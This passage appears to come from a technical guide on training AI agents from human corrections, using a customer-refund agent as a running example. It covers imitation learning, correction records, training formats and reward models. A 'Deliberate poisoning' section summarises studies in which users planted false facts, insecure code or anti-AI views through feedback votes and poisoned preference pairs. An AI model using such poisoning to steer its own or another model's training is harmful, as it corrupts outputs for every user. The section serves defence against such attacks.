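This problem is known as distribution shift, or covariate shift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much damage it can do. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert visited. If one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, it may get every later step wrong. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the policy's total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as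 T²ε.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on some expert runs.
2. Let the policy run, and have the expert give the right action for each state it visits.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

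After enough rounds, and under some conditions on the training method, the best of these policies satisfies

```
extra cost ≤ u · T · ε′ + a constant
```

Here ε′ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states that the policies visited during training. The number u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If both error rates are 0.01, u = 1 and the constant is ignored, the bound for a 30-step run is 0.3 with DAgger and 9 with expert runs alone. For the refund agent's four steps, the bounds are 0.04 and 0.16. The benefit of DAgger therefore grows with the length of the run. It shrinks when u is large, which happens when mistakes are hard to undo, such as an excessive refund that the company can't get back.

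Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. A policy trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of data. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from farther away, so the training data had no examples of getting past an obstacle from right in front of it.

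For the refund agent, this suggests another use for the original log. The reviewer can keep the $84.00 call and its observation and correct only the message, so that the agent admits the overpayment and alerts a supervisor. Every event before the new message really happened, and the example shows the agent how to recover from its mistake. The $84.00 call should serve only as context, so that the agent doesn't learn to repeat it.

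*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) speculates that developers with plenty of data may seldom need to keep going back to the expert, and proposes methods that adjust stored expert runs to the states the policy visits. These methods still need stored runs that are relevant to the policy's mistakes, and a new refund agent may not have many.

### Letting a stronger model take over

DAgger collects the right action at every state but doesn't carry it out to see where it leads. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language-model agents that fix software bugs. A weaker student model begins each task. At a random point within the first 30 turns, a stronger model takes over with the full history and works until the end. The researchers could check a finished run with the software's own tests, which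 isn't possible with a single suggested action, and they kept only the runs that passed.

They first confirmed that students drift away from the expert. They ran two student models and the expert 50 times each on ten problems, converted the histories to numerical representations, and measured the distance between them. The gap grew sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and kept growing, even though the students had learned from the expert's runs.

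In the main experiment, the student had 32 billion parameters and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems:

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
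| Takeovers and expert runs, also training on the student's steps | 31.8% |
| Takeovers and expert runs, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

With about the same amount of data, the mixture did better than expert runs alone. The difference between 36.0% and 40.0% is only 20 problems, so some of it could be chance. But a seven-billion-parameter student also gained more from takeovers than from full expert runs.

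Training on the student's own steps removed almost all the gain for the larger student. All these runs succeeded, but their first part still contained the mistakes that the expert had to fix. A refund team should leave the agent's wrong steps out of imitation training, even when the customer got the right refund in the end. It should also look for bad habits in successful runs, since some students read files over and over before the task was solved.

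The takeovers also go out of date, because the student stops making the old mistakes as it improves and the recorded histories match its behavior less and less. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new takeovers in several rounds, and *LLM4Cov* (2026) uses staged training for the same reason in a system that tests hardware designs.

No people made corrections in this experiment. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could take over instead, but a person would need far longer to finish a software task of up to 80 turns than to fix a refund. A person would step in after noticing a problem, whereas the researchers switched models at random. The results support starting corrections from the agent's own states, but they don't show how many human takeovers a team would need.

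### Taking over from a robot

Robotics provides more evidence on human takeovers. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. During training, the robot attempts a task, sometimes on its own and sometimes with an operator who can take over by remote control. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and a second model uses these results to estimate how much progress each action made. The robot's model then trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled as such. When the robot is in use, its model gets the "good" label as an instruction.

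Actions by the operator always get the "good" label, whatever the second model estimates. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adopts the same rule for humanoid robots in shops. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes operators always make good corrections. A refund team that used this rule would label a mistaken correction to $52.50 as good.

Each round of training on assembling cardboard boxes used 600 attempts without an operator and 360 with interventions. After two rounds, the robot assembled twice as many boxes per hour as before. On two harder tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

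These gains don't all come from human corrections, since the robot also improved on two simpler laundry tasks without any. In one of them, it learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. The main experiments don't compare training with and without interventions on the same task, so we don't know how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes but not subtler faults such as slowness, partly because taking over disrupts the task and operators don't correct consistently.

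### Rewinding before the correction

An operator who takes over after a mistake shows the robot how to recover from it. To show how to avoid it, the operator has to go back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, built a system that allows this for a two-armed robot:

1. The operator sees an error and rewinds the robot to a state just before it began. The system saves the stretch it has undone as the wrong continuation.
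2. A headset shows the operator what the scene looked like at that moment, and the operator puts the objects back.
3. The operator guides the robot through the task correctly, which gives the right continuation.

This produces two continuations from the same state, one by the robot and one by a person. It is the physical equivalent of resuming from a checkpoint, except that the operator also restores the outside world.

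The two paths soon separate, so most later states belong to only one of them. For states on the wrong path, the system computes a smooth movement back to the right path and uses it as the preferred action. This works for the position of a robot arm but has no obvious equivalent for refunds, since there is no sensible path between a message about $84.00 and one about $31.50. A language-model agent can use the pair at the shared state, but the later steps need their own corrections.

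Wu and colleagues compared their method with four others on packing cosmetics, putting caps on pens, plugging in USB connectors and filling a pencil case. They used two starting models and three rounds of corrections. These are the success rates over the eight combinations of task and starting model:

| Method | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 84% | 80–88% |
| DAgger with more weight on new corrections | 89% | 85–93% |
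| Good and bad labels, as in π\*0.6 | 92% | 88–94% |
| Preferences between whole trajectories | 91% | 87–95% |
| FlowPRO | 96% | 92–99% |

FlowPRO beat ordinary DAgger by 8 to 15 percentage points, with an average gain of twelve. About five of those twelve points came from giving new corrections more weight, which a team could do without using the wrong continuations. The remaining seven are better evidence that it helps to learn from the wrong continuation as well as the right one. All the methods used the same data collection procedure, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewinding works better than an ordinary takeover.

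The wrong continuations helped most in unfamiliar situations. After one round of training on the cosmetics task, the full method succeeded 94% of the time with objects in familiar positions and 91% in new ones. Imitating only the right actions gave 90% and 75%. Training on the pairs with DPO alone did worse than imitation, succeeding only 13% and 5% of the time, because it made even the right actions less likely. FlowPRO prevents this by adding imitation of the right actions and a penalty for moving too far from the earlier policy.

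The operator still has to decide when to rewind and how far. If the robot goes back too little, the demonstration starts after the error has begun. If it goes back too far, the wrong continuation includes good movements, and training may discourage those too.

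## The record to store for each correction

Whether a reviewer edits a saved log or takes over from a running agent, the engineer who later trains on the correction has only the stored record to work from. Suppose the refund team starts with a table designed for verdicts:

| Run | Reviewer | Score | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7731 | R12 | 0 | wrong amount |

This is enough to count failures and to ask R12 about them. Other uses need more fields:

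| Field to add | In the refund case | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input and context | The request, the agent's instructions and tools, the order and the policy | All training, since every loss depends on what the agent had read |
| Unaltered original | Refund of $84.00 | Preference pairs and blind checks |
| Corrected version | Refund of $31.50 | Imitation of the right answer |
| Step edited | The third of four | Cutting the run at the error, and step-level labels |
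| Reason | The policy covers only the damaged item | Finding the corrections to withdraw if the policy changes |
| Verdict on each version | Original wrong, correction right | Telling a right answer from one that is merely better |
| Model version and sampling settings | The November model, temperature 0.7 | Checking whether the current agent still makes the mistake |
| Time spent, next to the reviewer's ID | 95 seconds | Spotting reviews that were too quick to be careful |
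| Whether the correction ran | No | Separating real tool results from guesses |
| Permission to train | Yes, until the end of 2027 | Using the data lawfully and removing it on request |

The record needs to contain the order and policy text that the agent read at the time. Storing links would save space, but a month later the order page shows a refund of $84.00, and the policy page may have new wording.

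The model's name can be just as unreliable. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, has one field for the model that a program requested (such as "gpt-4") and another for the model that answered (such as "gpt-4-0613"). A team should store both, because a provider can change the model behind a general name.

A team can store the original run in an existing format, such as Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*. It covers messages, tool calls and their results, and optionally the log-probability of each token the model wrote. An engineer can use the log-probabilities to work out whether the model was likely to make the $84.00 call (probability 0.6, say) or unlikely to (0.01). Harbor's validator checks that each tool result refers to a real call, but it doesn't compare their contents. It would accept a log in which a reviewer had changed the call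 to $31.50 and left the result at $84.00, so the record needs a separate field for whether the corrected call was run.

### How existing tools store corrections

LangSmith, LangChain's platform for monitoring agents, attaches feedback to a whole run or to one step in it. In LangChain's *Feedback data format*, each record has a score, a comment, an optional `correction` object and the ID of the user who gave the feedback. Two reviewers can therefore leave separate corrections for the same step.

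The `correction` field has no fixed meaning. LangSmith's *Feedback* reference page allows a string, a dictionary or nothing in the field, and its page on creating feedback describes the content as the "proper ground truth" for the run. But LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores* uses the same field to replace a score that an automatic evaluator got wrong. A script that exported every correction for the agent to imitate would also include some of these replacement scores. The team can prevent this by giving corrected outputs their own label in the record's `key` field.

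Langfuse's *Corrected Outputs* stores a correction as a special type of score, with the corrected text as its value. It allows only one correction for each trace (a whole run) or "observation" (a single step in Langfuse, not a tool's result). If one reviewer enters $31.50 and another thinks the customer should get nothing without a photo, the second reviewer must either overwrite the first correction or leave it alone. The team then has no record of the disagreement, which might have shown that the policy is unclear. The editor also saves while the reviewer types, so a reviewer interrupted while entering $31.50 could leave a refund of $3 in the database. A "finished" field would let the export skip incomplete corrections.

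MLflow, an open-source platform for developing AI applications, separates the two things that LangSmith's field can hold. Databricks' *Human feedback* distinguishes "feedback", which judges what the application produced, from an "expectation", which gives what it should have produced. An expectation can list several acceptable answers, and Databricks' *Label during development* shows one with three ways of stating that Paris is the capital of France. Such a list would suit a confirmation message, which can have many good wordings, but not the dispute over the photo, because $31.50 and $0 can't both be right.

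Potato exports three files. One contains the original and corrected runs, with an edit distance and any reason for each changed field. The other two are ready for SFT and DPO, and have one entry for each reviewer who edited a run. They therefore keep competing corrections but omit approvals. If one reviewer changes the refund and two others leave it unchanged, the training files contain only the one edit.

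OpenAI's *PRM800K* (2023) consists almost entirely of verdicts, with about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in model-written solutions to math problems. In the first phase, labelers could write their own step if they had rated all the model's candidates as wrong, and OpenAI stored it in a field called `human_completion`. OpenAI dropped this option in the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, so the field is always null there.

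Another PRM800K field, `chosen_completion`, gives the number of the candidate that the solution continued with. According to the documentation, null means the solution continued with the labeler's own step instead. In the documentation's sample record, however, both fields are null at the last step because the labeler had found an error and stopped. Code that followed the documented rule would look for a human-written step there and find none.

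The LangSmith, Langfuse, Potato and PRM800K formats have no dedicated field for permission or for whether the corrected step ran. LangSmith and Langfuse have general metadata fields where a team could store both.

### Recording an empty edit

An unchanged output is ambiguous, which is why the review screen needs a separate verdict. The database has to keep the different cases apart too. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds in a month:

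| What the reviewer did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Corrected the output | 50 |
| Saw it and accepted it | 300 |
| Saw a fault but did not think it worth fixing | 100 |
| Did not see it | 550 |

Reviewers fully accepted 300 of the 450 outputs they saw, or 67%, and only those 300 are good evidence that the agent should keep doing what it did. But if the database stores null for the last three rows, 950 of the 1,000 cases look the same, and the agent appears to get 95% of refunds right.

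The record therefore needs a status field with a separate value for each row. "Gave up" should be another value, as it is in PRM800K, for reviewers who read the case but couldn't decide. The reviewer should set the status by pressing a button, since opening a page doesn't prove that anyone read it. Each step also needs its own status, because a reviewer may study the refund call without looking at the order lookup.

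A similar problem arises with step ratings in Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*. By default, the tool stores 0 for a step that nobody marked. If a project turns on neutral ratings, 0 means the reviewer judged the step neutral, and an unmarked step is stored as null. A team that changes this setting mid-project will have zeros with two different meanings, and can't tell them apart unless it recorded the setting.

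### The refund case as a complete record

Here is the refund case with all these fields. The descriptions under "instructions" and "tools" stand in for the full texts.

```json
{
  "record_id": "C-0412",
  "format_version": 3,
  "run_id": "7731",
  "planted_error": false,
  "context": {
    "request": "Item A arrived broken.",
    "instructions": "full text of the agent's instructions",
    "tools": "full definitions of the four tools"
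  },
  "model": {
    "requested": "support-agent",
    "answered": "support-agent-2026-11-03",
    "temperature": 0.7,
    "top_p": 1.0,
    "seed": 418
  },
  "original": [
    {"step": 1, "action": "get_order(1182)",
     "result": "item A 31.50, item B 52.50"},
    {"step": 2, "action": "read_policy()",
     "result": "Refund damaged items only."},
    {"step": 3, "action": "refund(1182, 84.00)",
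     "result": "refunded 84.00"},
    {"step": 4, "action": "send('We have refunded your order.')",
     "result": "sent"}
  ],
  "review": [
    {"step": 1, "status": "accepted"},
    {"step": 2, "status": "accepted"},
    {"step": 3, "status": "corrected", "verdict": "wrong",
     "correction": "refund(1182, 31.50)",
     "reason": "The policy covers only the damaged item",
     "executed": "no"},
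    {"step": 4, "status": "corrected", "verdict": "wrong",
     "correction": "send('We have refunded $31.50 for the damaged item.')",
     "reason": "Has to match the refund call",
     "executed": "no"}
  ],
  "reviewer": {"id": "R12", "group": "employee",
               "seconds": 95, "finished": true},
  "blind_check": {"step": 3, "checker": "R07",
                  "preferred": "correction", "acceptable": true},
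  "permission": {"customer_text": "yes", "reviewer_text": "yes",
                 "model_drafted_text": "none",
                 "expires": "2027-12-31"},
  "used_in": []
}
```

The "planted_error" field marks test cases so they can be kept out of the training data. PRM800K has a similar flag for its quality-control questions. The format version matters because formats change. For example, Harbor's page lists version 1.4 of its trajectory format as current, while the *atif* package on PyPI, an independent implementation, already follows version 1.8.

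Both corrected steps have "executed" set to "no", because the $84.00 had already gone out when R12 opened the case. The team should therefore leave the new message out of training until it has rerun the corrected call in a test environment. It can then change the value to "test" and add the result.

### Converting the record for training

The corrected refund call is usable immediately because everything before it happened. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, accepts the call in several forms, which *Dataset formats and types* describes. Below, TASK stands for the request, instructions and tools, and CONTEXT stands for TASK plus the first two steps and their results.

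```
SFT
{"prompt": CONTEXT, "completion": "refund(1182, 31.50)"}

Pairwise
{"prompt": CONTEXT, "chosen": "refund(1182, 31.50)",
 "rejected": "refund(1182, 84.00)"}

Single-output labels
{"prompt": CONTEXT, "completion": "refund(1182, 84.00)", "label": false}
{"prompt": CONTEXT, "completion": "refund(1182, 31.50)", "label": true}

Step-level labels
{"prompt": TASK,
 "completions": ["get_order(1182)",
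                 "[item A 31.50, item B 52.50] read_policy()",
                 "[Refund damaged items only.] refund(1182, 84.00)"],
 "labels": [true, true, false]}
```

These examples use plain text for simplicity. For SFT on real tool calls, TRL has a structured format with a field for the call and a separate `tools` column for the tool definitions. A team that didn't save the definitions with the context would have to reconstruct them.

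The pairwise form works for DPO and for training a reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, the method for single-bit labels, uses the third form. If Hugging Face's trainer for this method receives pairs instead, it splits them and labels every chosen output true and every rejected one false. A correction from $84.00 to $52.50 would then be labeled true, even though $52.50 is better but still wrong. The team should create the single labels itself from the verdict on each version.

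The step-level form relies on the status fields. The first two labels are true because R12 accepted those steps; if the record contained only the edits, the labels would be guesses. The list stops at the first error, as the labeling did in PRM800K's second phase. Hugging Face's trainer for this form accepts only plain text and has no column for tool results, so they have to go in the step text. Here each result appears at the start of the next step. If "refunded 84.00" came directly after the refund call, the reward model would learn to judge calls using their results, which aren't available for a call that hasn't run yet.

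The full record is worth keeping because some data formats can't be converted into others. According to Hugging Face's table of possible conversions, a preference pair can become an SFT example or two single labels, but single labels can't become pairs, and no other format can become step-level labels. A team that keeps only its SFT file loses the record of the agent's mistakes.

OpenAI's guide to DPO calls the same parts of a pair `input`, `preferred_output` and `non_preferred_output`. Each output must be the assistant's last message, so correcting both the refund call and the confirmation would need two examples. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, which no longer accepts new users and lets eligible existing customers start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Together AI's *Preference tuning* has the same field names and also allows one assistant message per output, so the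 format will remain in use after the platform closes. Still, the closure is a good reason not to store corrections only in one provider's format.

### Privacy and ownership

The context is essential for training, but it is the most sensitive part of the record. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool calls and results may contain sensitive information. It lets logging software filter or shorten messages, but careless filtering could remove the item prices that make $31.50 the right answer. For training, the team could replace names and addresses with placeholders and keep prices and item descriptions. Corrections and reasons need the same treatment, because a reviewer may have typed the customer's name into either.

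The company should set one retention period for each run and its corrections. LangSmith and Langfuse link feedback to a run by its ID, so if the company deletes the run first, the correction loses its original and its context. Leaving feedback can also make LangSmith keep a run for longer, so a reviewer who clicks "reject" may unintentionally cause a customer's data to be kept longer. A setting in LangChain's *CreateFeedbackOptions* prevents this.

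Corrections raise a question of ownership that verdicts mostly avoid, because a rewritten message is the reviewer's own writing. An employment contract may give the company the right to train on it, but a freelancer's agreement may not, and customers who edit a reply may not have agreed to this at all. If another company's model drafted the correction, that company's terms may restrict training on it. The refund record therefore has separate permissions for the customer's text, the reviewer's text and any model-drafted text. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a single MIT license for all of PRM800K, but blanket permission is much easier to arrange for math problems than for customers' complaints.

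If somebody withdraws permission, the team has to find every training example made from the record. An extra column with the record ID makes this possible. According to Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*, when TRL splits a preference pair into two rows, it copies extra columns to both. The "used_in" field lists the models trained on those examples. Deleting the examples doesn't change those models, so the company may also have to retrain them.

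### Deliberate poisoning

Some people who give feedback want to make the system worse. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could plant false facts in a model trained on user feedback, push it toward writing insecure code, or spread invented financial news. The changes affected the model's answers to everyone.

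This user could only vote on outputs that the model happened to produce. An edit box removes that limit by letting an attacker type the desired output directly. That study didn't cover edit boxes, but it would be unwise to assume that corrections from the public are safer than votes.

The danger may depend on how the team uses the text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset to make models express unsolicited negative views of AI. The two models learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other. This may be because DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between two outputs, whereas SFT directly makes the target text more likely. If so, a poisoned correction would do more harm as an SFT target than as half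 of a DPO pair. But even a 7% success rate would be expensive for an agent that pays refunds.

General tests may not reveal the damage. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing random labels had little effect, but reversing labels chosen to target safety made the models much worse at judging safety. The models kept their general ability to judge chat responses. A refund team that looked only at average customer satisfaction could similarly miss a change confined to one kind of refund.

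A source field helps the team trace such changes, but the standard ones are rather coarse. Langfuse's *Scores Data Model* allows three sources for a score: the API, an automatic evaluator or a human annotation. A customer's edit and an employee's script could both arrive through the API and get the same value. IDs can also be too general. In the Databricks example with the three sentences about Paris, the human source is a quality team's shared email address, which wouldn't identify who wrote a bad correction.

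The refund record therefore names one person and the group they belong to. If thirty new customer accounts submit corrections that raise refunds in the same week, the team can find those records, remove them and retrain. It can also limit how many training examples any one person contributes, and keep customers' corrections out of the data until an employee has checked them against the policy.

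## Making preference pairs and training a reward model

A reward model learns from pairs of outputs, so the team first has to turn each clean correction record into a pair. The simplest pair ranks the corrected output above the original, which in the refund case means the $31.50 call above the $84.00 one. The corrected message can't be used in a pair until the team has rerun the call.

### From one correction to several pairs

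A reviewer who both chooses and edits provides more pairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, annotators chose between responses from two models and could then improve the winner by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen, rejected. For tool use, annotators compared two messages with the same context, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message, so later tool results matched the corrected call.

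Suppose the refund reviewer first sees two outputs, one refunding $84.00 and one sending the customer to the manufacturer. The reviewer picks the refund and changes it to $31.50. Three outputs in order yield three pairs. (In general, n outputs yield n(n − 1)/2.) If the untrained reward model scores the two refunds 0.4 and 1.2, as before, and the referral −0.5, the pairs have these losses:

| Pair | Difference in score | Loss | Slope |
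|---|---|---|---|
| $31.50 over $84.00 | −0.8 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| $84.00 over the referral | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| $31.50 over the referral | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Together, the slopes push the $31.50 refund up by 0.98, the $84.00 refund down by 0.54 and the referral down by 0.44. The $84.00 refund falls less than it would with the first pair alone, because the reviewer preferred it to the referral. Nobody directly compared the $31.50 refund with the referral, so that pair relies on the reviewer's preferences being consistent.

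Successive edits can also form a chain, as in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues. Suppose the agent proposes the refund call and the message together, and the reviewer corrects both before either takes effect. If the reviewer fixes the amount first, each version is better than the one before. The two edits then yield two pairs of neighboring versions, plus a third pair if the team also compares the first version with the last. But if the reviewer fixes the message first, the middle version would refund $84.00 while telling the customer they had received $31.50, which is arguably worse than the original. Neighboring versions therefore make reliable preference pairs only when each edit is an improvement even without the later ones.

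The team can also pair two continuations from a shared step, as FlowPRO did with robots. Here, one continuation contains the $84.00 call, its result and the original message, while the other contains the $31.50 call, its result from the test environment and the new message. The two messages can't form a separate pair as they stand, because they follow different tool results.

| Construction | Pairs in the refund case | Pairs in which the agent wrote both outputs |
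|---|---|---|
| Corrected over original | 1 | 0 |
| Edited, chosen and rejected | 3 | 1 |
| Chain of two edits | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Two continuations from the refund call | 1 | 0 |

More pairs don't provide proportionally more evidence. If the reviewer misread the policy, every pair containing their edit is wrong for the same reason. The team can give each correction the same total weight, so that a case with three pairs counts no more than a case with one. It should also keep all pairs from one case together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, nearly identical pairs will appear in both.

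### A reward model trained on writers' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested how well a reward model can learn from edits. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that trained writers had edited, with about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one example, the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

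They trained models on 1,000 of these cases in two ways. In one, the model picked the better of the original and edited paragraphs, with each pair shown in both orders so that it couldn't rely on position. In the other, it predicted the score of a single paragraph. The most accurate model was ModernBERT-Large, trained on both kinds of example. It is a fairly small model that reads text but doesn't generate it, and it did better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B trained on the same edits.

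To test the models, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. The table shows how often each model picked the text that the dataset counted as better. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text, o3 is a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Skywork is a general-purpose reward model.

| Texts compared | Comparisons | Trained on edits | Pangram | o3 | Skywork |
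|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published authors and AI imitations | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 90.3% |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Published authors and student imitations | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% | 34.0% |
| Two AI outputs, judged by the public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
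| Average of the five | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% | 60.5% |

The edit-trained model has the highest average, but Pangram's result makes the average hard to interpret. Pangram detects AI text and doesn't judge quality, yet it did better than every other model that had no training on the edits. A model can evidently score well on this benchmark just by recognizing who wrote a text. The student imitations are a fairer test, because people wrote both texts. There the edit-trained model was right 67.3% of the time, so it had learned something beyond spotting AI writing. (The dataset assumes that the published author always wrote the better paragraph.)

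On pairs of AI outputs, the edit-trained model did barely better than chance. Inconsistent judgments by the public may explain some of this, since no model in the study reached 60%. The benchmark also shows that an off-the-shelf language model is a risky substitute, since GPT-4o chose the published author's text over the AI imitation only 7.5% of the time. A team that used such a model to decide which human corrections were improvements might throw away most of the good ones.

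The researchers also tested their reward model with nine professional writers. They started with 100 AI-written drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. For each draft, a language model trained on the same writers' edits generated 20 revised versions, and the reward model picked the best. The writers then ranked the draft, a random revision and the reward model's choice. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best.

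The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons overall and in 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time. The difference in scores was therefore a useful sign of how far to trust the model's ranking.

These were all AI outputs, so the result is more encouraging than the 51.0% in the table. But the model that produced them was revising a single draft and had learned from the same edits as the reward model. A refund team could reasonably expect its reward model to work best on tasks and outputs close to those that reviewers have corrected.

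### Pairs from the moments around an intervention

There are more ways to build pairs from a live correction, because the operator decides when to step in as well as what to do. Wang and Fitzgerald compared several of these ways on their 876 corrections of a robot arm picking up objects and putting them down. Each record contained the arm's planned path, the moment of intervention and the operator's corrected path.

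For the movement after the intervention, the researchers ranked the corrected path above the planned one, first as a single pair of whole paths and then as 30 pairs of matching points. For the movement before the intervention, they tested the assumption that the robot's behavior gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment is better than the next, and the alternative assumption that it improves to a peak and then gets worse.

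They trained a small neural network on each set of pairs to assign a value to the robot's behavior at each moment. They then tested whether they could use these values to infer which of about 2,500 possible locations the person wanted the object to go to. They measured the error with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the target exactly. In a second test, they used the values to predict how many seconds remained before the person intervened.

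| Source of the pairs | Error in finding the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned paths, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Corrected and planned paths as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Before the intervention, steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before the intervention, rise and decline | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

Comparing the paths point by point was best for finding the goal. Comparing whole paths averages over every moment, which may hide where they differ most. Pairs from before the intervention were best for predicting when people would step in. Combining these two methods worked well on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

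Nobody has trained a robot on these values yet, so it's unknown whether they would lead to better movements or fewer corrections. Wang and Fitzgerald list this as the next step.

The assumption of a steady decline suits a robot arm that drifts off course, but it would be wrong for the refund agent. Looking up the order and reading the policy were both correct, and the second was no worse than the first. If an operator watches those two steps and intervenes only at the refund call, the timing is still some evidence that the earlier steps were acceptable. It doesn't prove that the error began with the call, since the operator may not have been able to see the agent's reasoning.

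### Length and human phrasing

In a pair made from a correction, the agent wrote the rejected version and a person wrote or edited the chosen one. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by recognizing human phrasing, without learning anything about refunds. It may also be able to lower its loss by favoring longer messages. The original message, "We have refunded your order.", has 28 characters, and the corrected one has 45. If most corrections add an explanation, the model may learn to score messages higher for their length.

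The size of this problem depends on the task. In the data from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, human editors lengthened answers about code by an average of 782 characters, or 35%, often by adding comments or handling unusual cases. Edits to general answers added only 34 characters on average, and edits to answers in languages other than English removed 91. A reward model trained on all these edits could learn to prefer longer code without learning to prefer longer text in general.

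To check for such cues, a team can train a simple classifier to identify the chosen output from its length and formatting alone. If the classifier is right much more than half the time, the reward model could be relying on the same cues. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar check on pairs in which one model always wrote the chosen output and another always wrote the rejected one. Length easily distinguished the two outputs for two of the three model families but not for the third, so the researchers also looked at features such as bold text.

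A cue can be present in the data without the reward model relying on it. Testing for reliance requires pairs in which the cue favors the worse message. The team could take a held-out refund and write two new messages, one with the right amount in the agent's usual style and one with the wrong amount in a reviewer's style. A reward model that prefers the second message has learned to favor the reviewer's style.

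The most direct remedy is to add pairs like these to the training data, a form of counterfactual data augmentation that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses to reduce biases in preference models. The added examples target a specific bias, so the team has to find the bias first. The team could also have one model rewrite both halves of every pair in the same style, then use software to check that the amounts haven't changed.

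The team can also use pairs in which people edited both responses. NVIDIA's researchers did this by ranking edits that followed the critiques above edits that ignored them. Even in these pairs, length was a clue to which edit was better, because the better edits were about 155 characters longer on average.

Removing cues such as errors and length may show that a reward model is less capable than its scores suggested. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces 1,800 pairs of texts, in English and Chinese, that are matched in length and free of grammatical errors and factual mistakes. The usual kind of reward model picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, although such models reach 95% on a standard benchmark. Some of this drop is no cause for concern, since an error is a good reason to prefer the other text. But the drop suggests that a refund team should report accuracy separately for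 pairs of equal length.

### Failures that nobody reports

Corrections come mostly from failures that people notice, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. Customers are more likely to report a refund that is too small than one that is too large. Suppose 40 of 1,000 refunds are too small and 40 are too large. Customers report 30 of the small ones, and an employee happens to notice two of the large ones. The team then has 30 corrections that raise a refund and two that lower it.

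A reward model trained on these 32 corrections could learn that a larger refund is always better. It would be right on 94% of similar corrections in a held-out test, but it would still score an $84.00 refund above a $31.50 one. Ordinary held-out data can't reveal this mistake because they come from the same complaints.

The test is to review a random sample of refunds, whether or not anyone complained. At the error rates above, 500 random cases should include about 20 refunds that are too small and 20 that are too large. If the reward model does much worse on these errors than on errors found through complaints, the complaints have biased it.

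The errors from such reviews should go into the training data. The team can also weight each correction by one divided by the chance that such an error gets noticed. In the example, that chance is 30 in 40 for small refunds and 2 in 40 for large ones, so the weights are 1.33 and 20, and each group has a total weight of 40. However, half the total weight would then come from two cases, so one reviewer's mistake could badly skew the model. Weights help when every kind of error is reasonably common in the data. If one kind is very rare, the team needs to review more random cases.

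### Outputs that nobody edited

An output that a reviewer leaves unchanged can't form a preference pair by itself, because the original and reviewed versions are identical and always get the same score. Labeling every such output "good" can still do harm, because reviewers often accept wrong suggestions, as the radiologists did in the mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.

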